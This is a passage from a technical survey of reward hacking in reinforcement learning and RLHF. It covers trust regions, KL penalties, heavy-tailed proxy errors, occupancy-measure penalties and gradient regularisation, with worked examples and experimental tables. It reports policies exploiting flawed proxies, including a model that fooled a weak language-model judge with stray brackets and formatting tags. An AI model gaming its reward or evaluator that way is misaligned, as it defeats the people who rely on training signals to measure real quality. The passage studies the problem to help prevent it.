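| Step | Ordinary action | Good action | Overrated action | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
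| 14 | 0.681 | 0.307 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 21 | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.037 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.272 | 0.607 | 0.122 | 0.85 | −0.61 |
| 40 | 0.096 | 0.585 | 0.319 | 1.22 | −2.61 |
| 60 | 0.004 | 0.198 | 0.798 | 1.79 | −7.78 |

The true return doubles by step 14, and over those steps the policy mostly shifts from the ordinary action to the good one. The covariance reaches zero at a total strength of about 1.39. By step 21 the policy is worse than the starting policy, and in the long run the true return tends to −10. The proxy return rises at every step, as the theorem guarantees. The divergences of the first 40 updates add up to less than 0.08 nats, but the policy at step 40 diverges from the starting policy by 2.66 nats.

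With η = 0.01, the policy's value peaks at step 139 and falls below its starting point at step 209. Under a hard limit of 0.01 on D_KL(π_new‖π), the agent takes larger steps, and the policy's value passes its peak at the fourth update and is below its starting point at the seventh.

Making the overrated action rarer at the start helps less than one might expect. If its starting probability is one in a million, the good action has time to take over, and the true return climbs to 0.94 at step 56 before falling below zero at step 93. The thousandfold reduction in starting probability delays the step at which the overrated action becomes more likely than the good one by only 69 steps, from 47 to 116. The delay is ln(1000)/0.1 = 69 because the ratio of the overrated action's probability to the good action's grows by a factor of e^0.1 at each step.

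### Training methods with a moving reference

Some recent methods for training language models deliberately anchor their penalty to a moving policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) considers agents that call tools and take minutes to finish an episode. Training cannot wait for these episodes, so it uses data from slightly older versions of the model. The method measures the KL penalty from whichever version generated the data, so it needs no separate reference model. It also fits the logarithm of each probability ratio to a target by least squares, which avoids the raw ratios that PPO has to clip.

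Zhang is concerned with the mismatch between the model that generates the data and the one being trained. The anchor suits that purpose but does not limit total drift. If each round fits its target exactly and the next round collects data from the result, the whole-response version, which treats each response as one action, follows the exponential path above. The token-level version uses advantages, which change as the policy changes. Its path generally differs because its one-step token targets multiply to the whole-response target only if their normalising constants add up to the same total for every response.

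Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, show an example of such drift in an image generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text in images, with a reward for how accurately character-recognition software could read it. The training target was a reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, and the reference followed the current model as a moving average. When the reference followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The generator eventually produced plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned a high reward but ignored the rest of the prompt.

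Their comparison with earlier methods shows a similar loss of quality. DiffusionNFT, which also uses a moving reference, raised the text-accuracy score from 0.59 to 0.97, but its score on ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty measured from a fixed model, reached 0.92 on text accuracy and kept ImageReward at 0.87. These numbers do not isolate the effect of the moving reference, because the methods differ in other ways and ImageReward is a learned proxy. The test that changed only the reference's speed is more direct, but its evidence of lost quality consists of example images.

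### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In a problem with many states, repeated updates do not collapse into one large update, because the advantages change with the policy. There are still theorems about where the updates lead. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the natural policy gradient, whose updates are close to TRPO's when steps are small. For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, the update is

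π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η A^π(s,a)/(1−γ)).

This is the one-state formula with advantages in place of rewards. If the advantages are exact, the update never lowers the return, whatever the size of η, because it shifts probability towards actions with higher advantages in every state, as exact policy iteration does.

Agarwal and colleagues then bound the distance to the optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting policy that chooses evenly among its |A| actions, the return after T updates satisfies

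J(π*) − J(π_T) ≤ ln|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

The proof uses the KL divergence D_KL(π*‖π_t) from the optimal policy, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall at update t is 1/η times the sum of two terms. The first is the amount by which the update reduces this divergence, and the second is the average of ln Z over the same states, where Z is the update's normalising constant. Over T updates, the first term sums to at most the initial divergence, which is at most ln|A|. The second sums to at most η/(1−γ) times the total improvement in return when starting from those states, and that improvement is at most 1/(1−γ). Adding the two bounds and dividing by ηT bounds the average shortfall. The same bound holds for the last policy, which is at least as good as the average because the return never falls.

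At γ = 0.9, 2,000 updates bring the return within 0.1 of optimal if η is at least (1−γ)² ln|A|. The bound does not depend on the number of states or on the mismatch factor from conservative policy iteration. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that no analysis can improve the dependence on T for a fixed η across all problems. In the worst case for a given T, the gap between the best and second-best actions is about 1/(ηT), just too small for T updates to separate them. On any one problem the shortfall can eventually shrink much faster, and *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) cites several proofs of an exponential rate in the tabular case. In the three-action example, the overrated action's lead over the good one grows by a factor of e^0.1 at every update.

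Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove convergence for a version closer to TRPO. Like TRPO, it weights the divergence in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, but it replaces the hard limit with a penalty and reverses the order of the policies in the KL divergence. With a table of values and a known model, the shortfall after N updates is of order 1/((1−γ)²√N), for step sizes that shrink as 1/√N.

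Shani and colleagues' sampled version starts runs from a restart distribution and assumes that this distribution covers the states an optimal policy visits. It guarantees the quality of the best policy found so far, up to an error that depends on the number of samples, but does not require each update to improve the return. Its worst-case sample count grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ), while the count they give for conservative policy iteration grows with the fifth. At γ = 0.99, these powers differ by a factor of 10,000. They take this as a reason to doubt that policy search needs guaranteed improvement.

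Adding a bonus for random behaviour speeds up convergence but changes the optimal policy. Shani and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/N with the bonus, and *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves that the error falls by a constant factor per update when the values are exact. In a one-state problem with an entropy bonus of weight τ, the updates converge to π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ), which no longer depends on the starting policy. In the three-action example, this policy gives the overrated action a probability of at least one third for every τ, and the true return ends at −3 or lower.

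In all these theorems, the global optimum is the proxy's best policy. If that policy is harmful, a better convergence rate means that the agent reaches it sooner. An agent that violates the theorems' assumptions, because it explores poorly or its network cannot represent the proxy's best policy, may never find the exploit. This gives some protection, but it comes from the algorithm's failure to optimise, so nobody can count on it when the agent or its training improves.

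Measuring the distance between policies with KL divergence makes rare actions easier to find. Agarwal and colleagues show that an ordinary gradient step changes an action's parameter in proportion to the action's current probability. In the three-action example, the first update, before multiplying by the step size, is 0.0898 for the good action and 0.0019 for the overrated one. The natural gradient, which measures distance between policies more sensibly, cancels the probability, so the updates become 0.898 and 1.898. It therefore increases the overrated action's parameter more than the good action's from the first update, while the ordinary gradient barely changes it at first. Ordinary gradient ascent with small steps also reaches the global optimum eventually if the starting distribution covers every state, but it can take exponentially long.

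### Time to notice

One argument for small steps is that they leave time to notice trouble and stop, and the three-action example partly supports it. One update of strength 4 takes the true return from 0.09 to −2.61 and skips every good policy in between. Forty updates of strength 0.1 end at the same place but pass through the best policy on the path at step 14. If the operator has saved a copy of the policy at every step, that one is still available after the collapse. Smaller steps also leave more updates in which to intervene. After its peak, the return takes 7 updates to fall below its starting value at η = 0.1, and 70 at η = 0.01.

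The extra time is useful only if somebody measures something other than the proxy. In the example, the proxy return rises smoothly, with no kink at step 14, and the divergence of each update stays below 0.002. To an operator who tracks these two quantities, the run looks equally healthy at steps 10 and 40. The total divergence from the starting policy would show that the policy has moved a long way, but not when the movement turned harmful.

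Checking the policy's outputs works better, though how well depends on what the checker looks for. If someone who can recognise the overrated action reviews 100 outputs, the chance that at least one of them is that action is 10 per cent at the start, 71 per cent at step 14 and 98 per cent at step 21. Estimating the average true reward is harder. The average has dropped to −0.12 at step 25, but an estimate from 100 outputs has a standard error of 0.27, so it could easily be above the peak of 0.18.

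The timing of the check matters as well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model much like the three-action example, with one good output and K bad ones that share a small probability ε. An automatic judge scores the bad outputs too high. Experts label some of the starting model's outputs, the designers correct the judge's scores on those outputs, and training then optimises the corrected scores. Suppose K = 100, ε = 0.001, the judge scores each bad output 1 point above the good one, and the total optimisation strength is 10. The paper's theorem then implies that, even with about 71,000 labels, at least 72 per cent of the final model's outputs are bad with 95 per cent probability. About half of the bad outputs are never labelled, because the starting model so rarely produces any one of them.

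Gradual training eases this problem because the bad outputs become more common as training proceeds, so a later sample is more likely to include them. This helps only if the checks continue during training and the results arrive before the policy has moved much further. At η = 0.1, if reviewers take 20 updates to report on the outputs from step 14, their report arrives at step 34, when the true return is already below −1.

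## Limits on distance from a fixed reference policy

Unlike a trust region, a penalty measured from a fixed reference policy limits the total distance that a long training run can cover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reference is usually the starting model, training maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL(π‖π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y the response, r the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual token-by-token version. The reward model scores the finished response, while each token costs β times the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference.

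For a single prompt, the objective has the same form as one penalised update from the previous section, with π_ref in place of the current policy and β in place of 1/η. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Limiting each update changes how quickly training approaches this policy, but not which policy is best. Many systems combine such a limit with the penalty. GRPO, for example, originally used both clipping and a KL penalty towards the initial model.

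In the three-action example, a penalty of β = 0.7 stops the agent near the best policy on its path, with a true return of 0.18. With β = 0.25 the true return settles at −2.61, and with β = 0.1 at about −10. The penalty prevents the collapse only if β is large enough, and the proxy reward doesn't show how large it must be.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes with distance from the reference policy. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy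 and tracked the large model's score.

The two optimisation methods were PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of the resulting best-of-n policy from the initial model is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the true reward's gain:

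- best-of-n: d(a − bd);
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under both formulas the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b and the gain is gone at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the policy could be optimised further before the true reward fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

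The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, only PPO's limit, which keeps each policy near a recent one. The true score still rose and fell. The divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when small steps all point the same way.

At a given divergence from the initial model, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no measurably higher true reward. The penalty only made the true score level off sooner, so Gao and colleagues compare it to early stopping. The one-state formula predicts this, because each value of β selects a point on the same path. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also observed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and could not explain why.

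KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how much a policy has been optimised. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar proxy reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the true reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding very little divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model.

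### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy picks responses without knowing their rewards. For any policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference and any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

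gain in true reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The second term comes from the average of exp(t·reward) under the reference, which is finite if the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best t then gives a gain of at most σ√(2K), which explains the square-root growth at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves.

A second limit comes from the data. M pairwise comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the gain is at most

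σ√( 2 · min{K, ln(1+2pM)} ).

The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the judge's labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better.

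The theory predicts that true reward levels off as the policy diverges further from the reference, because its proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. The decline seen in experiments must therefore come from errors in the trained reward model that an ideal one would not make.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit of σ√(2K) depends on how rare extreme rewards are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax). If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of exp(t·reward) is infinite for every t > 0, so the inequality gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that none exists in this case, because for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a proxy return above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

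Let Q be the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, shifted to have mean zero, and let q(t) be the probability that a reward drawn from Q exceeds t. Given a constant c and a threshold t > c, we can construct a new distribution by scaling up the probabilities of all rewards above t by the same factor, so that their total rises from q(t) to c/t, and scaling down the rest to compensate.

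The new distribution moves a probability of c/t − q(t) from rewards that average less than zero to rewards that average more than t, so its mean is more than t(c/t − q(t)) = c − t·q(t). Since Q has a finite mean, t·q(t) goes to zero as t grows. For large enough t, the mean of the new distribution therefore exceeds any given number below c.

The probability ratio is constant on each side of t, so the KL divergence has just two terms:

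(1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t)/(1 − q(t)) ] + (c/t) · ln[ (c/t)/q(t) ].

The first term vanishes because both of its probabilities approach 1. The second is at most (c/t)·ln(1/q(t)), because c/t is below 1. Heavy tails mean that, for any a > 0, ln(1/q(t)) is below a·t once t is large enough, so the second term is below a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero while the mean stays near c or higher. Since c was arbitrary, the proxy return has no upper limit.

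A language model can produce this shift if the probability of each response is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, and each token gets its conditional probability under the new distribution over responses. The divergence between the original and new models over whole responses then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 2. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds about 20 to the mean, because rewards above a million average two million in this distribution. The proxy return rises from 2 to 22 at a KL divergence of 0.00015, far below TRPO's limit of 0.01 per update. If the extreme rewards are errors and the responses are ordinary, the true return hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

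If rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, no KL limit above zero bounds the rise in the return. The improvement theorems avoid this problem by assuming that advantages are bounded. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 can't change the return by more than 0.009.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. If an extreme reward has a probability of 10⁻¹² per response, a run that samples a million responses has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward may rise too. They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on the divergence. Once the policy reaches the cap, it can raise the proxy return at no extra KL by making its rare exploits more extreme, and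 can raise it further by giving up some quality in ordinary responses to free KL for those exploits.

Switching away from KL does not necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error with a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a different error. For example, if clipping gives a trading agent the same reward for a large loss and a ruinous one, the agent has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

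Theoretical guarantees for KL-regularised learning with an inaccurate model tend to rely on assumptions that exclude the difficult cases. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves such guarantees for light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

### Light-tailed errors and independence

A KL penalty can work if the errors in the proxy reward are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true return grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

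The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). When the true reward V and the error X are independent, the factor for X doesn't affect the distribution of V, which shifts as if the agent had trained on V alone. This requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite for every β, as it is for normal distributions. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, a divergence of K nats raises the proxy return by 2√K and the true return by √K, so half the apparent gain is error and the true return never falls as K grows.

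Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Outputs with a very high U then mostly have a large X, which is possible only when V lies between −1 and 1. As the threshold on U rises, the average of V tends to 1, because a higher V makes the threshold slightly easier to reach. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but with either value the true reward stops growing.

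They also measured the tails of two open reward models. Rewards from a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did those from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's rewards on random sequences were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-reward sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, they could search only a tiny part of the space of sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

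If these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Neither do independent light-tailed errors, which would let the true reward keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward depend on each other, so that the features a reward model overrates are also features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF so far.

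### When the reference is only an imitation

A KL penalty prevents bad behaviour only to the extent that the reference policy rules it out. In RLHF, the reference is a predictive model trained to imitate text from people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using such a model as the reference weakens the constraint.

Suppose the people never take some harmful action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is good by the training standard. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from its reference, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite. KL divergence does not obey a triangle inequality, so being close to an imitator does not imply being close to the people it imitates.

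Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some event that has never happened before, and then pursue the proxy reward as effectively as possible. Past data can't refute this, so the imitator has to keep giving it some weight. If describing the event and the change in behavior makes the program 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of that of the original explanation. An agent can therefore behave normally until the event and then pursue the proxy reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats plus a small constant.

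More training data barely raises this penalty, because there are always simple events that have not happened before. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, but when Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, with a KL penalty, they found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviours in new situations and that reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet has a practical algorithm for this. They argue that limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy. The agent could then do anything with a small probability,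 whereas the KL penalty is infinite for an action that the reference never takes.

### Penalising what the agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the fixed reference but measure the distance differently. They call a proxy r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference.

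Their theorem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference, μ_π and μ_ref:

χ² = Σ μ_ref(s,a) · ( μ_π(s,a)/μ_ref(s,a) − 1 )².

Let G be the proxy gain over the reference, (1−γ)(J(π) − J(π_ref)), divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference's visits, and let G_true be the same quantity for the true reward. Then

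G_true ≥ (1/r) · ( G − √((1−r²)·χ²) ).

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's visits. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times a remainder W, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Averaging over the new policy's visits gives G = r·G_true + √(1−r²)·E_π[W]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_π[W] is at most √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

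The proof uses the variance of the reward, whereas the KL argument needs the average of an exponential of the reward. This difference matters when the reward has heavy tails. In the 1/t² example, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.00015 has a χ² divergence of about 100. Raising the threshold from 10⁶ to 10¹² while keeping c = 10 reduces the KL to about 3·10⁻¹⁰ but leaves χ² at about 100. The variance in that example is infinite, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does not apply, but the χ² penalty for the shift is still large. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1+χ²). For tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power of t, limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite, while limiting the KL divergence does not.

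The other change, from action probabilities to occupancy measures, matters when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can keep its action probabilities close to the reference by giving slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

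Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference's, and derives the penalty from that network's output. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
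|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the reference. The occupancy penalty clearly helped in the glucose task, where the KL penalty on actions was no better than doing nothing. In RLHF the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the spread between seeds, and in the pandemic task both penalties achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The researchers also chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it produced, which designers without access to the true reward can't do.

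### The worst reward that fits the correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which trains the agent against the worst true reward with correlation r, gives the smallest true gain that this correlation allows:

G_true ≥ r·G − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The derivation reverses the previous one by writing the true reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the shift that produced the proxy gain cannot also produce a loss through the remainder, which is why G² is subtracted from χ².

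Both bounds guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, those with G/√χ² above √(1−r²), but the robust version guarantees a larger one. In the three-action example, the correlation under the starting policy is 0.53, so the ratio has to exceed 0.85. It is 0.96 at step 14, where the true return peaks, 0.87 at step 20, and 0.84 at step 21, where the true return also falls below its starting value. The match is exact because, with three actions, only one remainder is possible up to its sign. At step 14 the true gain is 0.092. The robust bound also gives 0.092, while the earlier bound gives 0.072.

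Such a bound is only as good as the assumed correlation. If the designers believed r was 0.9, the threshold would be 0.44, and the policy at step 30 would still pass, with a ratio of 0.58 and a true return of −0.61. According to the paper, there is currently no principled way to choose r. In its experiments, r was set to whichever of several values gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

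In its experiments, the robust method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm and was competitive on the true reward. Part of the difference arose because the original implementation updated the network that estimates the divergence too few times, so the policy could avoid part of the penalty for visiting states that the reference never reached. Training that network more also improved the original algorithm.

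### What the penalty costs

A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference also prevents it from learning behavior far from the reference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without correcting the reward. Several recent large systems train without KL control, mostly on tasks where a rule can check the answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps a penalty but applies it to the reward model's internal representation of responses, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

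*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from February 2026, proposes to drop the reference altogether. Its argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so that similar responses deserve similar rewards. If a proxy gives very different rewards to two nearly identical responses, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy is likely to produce such pairs, so training should prefer flat regions. The method therefore maximises

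J(π) − λ·‖∇J(π)‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. To estimate the gradient of the second term, the algorithm moves the parameters slightly along ∇J, computes the gradient again on the same responses and divides the difference by the size of the move. In one mathematics experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

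The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The figures for general instructions are the percentage of responses that a language-model judge preferred to reference answers. The other figures are the percentage of GSM8K school mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
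| Instructions, learned reward | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, learned reward | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, rule checks the answer | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule checks the answer | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, language model judges | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language model judges | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

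When a rule checked the answers, there was little to exploit, and the KL penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8 points. When a weak language model was the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty learned to fool it with stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9 per cent. In that case, adding the penalty raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Gradient regularization did best in every row of the results, although the researchers tuned the strength of each method separately.

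The paper also tests resetting the KL reference to the current policy at intervals. In theory, i resets are equivalent to dividing β by i, for the reason given in the previous section. In a summarisation task, however, a model of 1 billion parameters won 78.1 per cent of comparisons when trained with resets and 62.2 per cent without, and no fixed β did as well as resets. The paper attributes the difference to the extra training between resets, which moves the policy to flatter regions. Resets gave no benefit for one of the four models.

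The theoretical argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. In many reasoning tasks the true reward is not smooth either, since changing one digit makes a correct answer wrong. In the directional-alignment experiments described earlier, general smoothing methods only delayed the collapse. If a proxy is wrong over a wide, flat region, gradient regularization could steer the policy into that region. The gradient norm rose in these experiments as hacking began, but in such a region it could stay low and give no warning.

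## Stopping rules and fresh measurement of the true objective

Limiting each step does not keep the proxy reward in agreement with the true one, so a designer who wants to protect the true objective has to add information about it. One way is to bound in advance how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and to stop training once that bound no longer rules out a decrease in the true reward. The other is to keep measuring the true reward on the current policy's behavior.

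### Goodhart's law as a turn at a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true return so often rises and then falls. Without the scaling factor 1−γ, the return of a policy whose occupancy measure is the vector η is simply

J(π) = Σ η(s,a) r(s,a),

which is linear in η. These vectors fill a polytope, a convex body with flat faces, because they satisfy a set of linear equations and none of their entries can be negative. The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies. On each face, the policy never takes some particular action in some particular state.

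A reward function is a direction in this space, and raising the return means moving in that direction. Only the part of the reward that lies within the polytope's own dimensions affects how policies rank, because the rest changes every policy's return by the same amount. Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between their projections onto those dimensions is zero.

Suppose the agent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. From a policy in the interior, it moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a face, where some action's probability is zero. It must then move along the face, and this new direction may lower the true return.

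A small example shows the turn. An agent starts each episode in one of two states with equal probability, chooses "on" or "off", and the episode ends. Choosing "off" always earns 0. Choosing "on" earns 3 in the first state and 1 in the second under the proxy, but 3 and −1 under the true reward. A policy is the pair of probabilities (p, q) of choosing "on" in the two states, so the polytope is a square. The proxy increases fastest in the direction (3, 1) and the true reward in the direction (3, −1), and the angle between them is 36.9 degrees.

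| Point on the path | p | q | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gain in the first state outweighs the loss in the second until p reaches 1. After that only q can still change, and raising it only lowers the return under the true reward.

Hitting a face does not always make the true return fall. If the true reward for choosing on in the second state were +0.5, for example, the true return would keep rising up to the corner. A fall is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is large, and it becomes more likely as training goes on because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction.

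### A test of gain per distance

The designer does not know the true reward, but may be able to say that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Let r̄ be the projected proxy reward and ‖·‖ ordinary Euclidean length. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 implies that a step from π to π' lowers the return under none of the possible true rewards if and only if

J(π') − J(π) ≥ sin θ · ‖r̄‖ · ‖η' − η‖,

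where J is the proxy return.

Let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy's direction, so that the proxy gain is ‖r̄‖ · ‖η' − η‖ · cos φ. A reward within an angle θ of the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ from the step, and the return under that reward falls if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The step therefore lowers the return under none of these rewards when φ is at most 90 degrees minus θ, or equivalently when cos φ ≥ sin θ.

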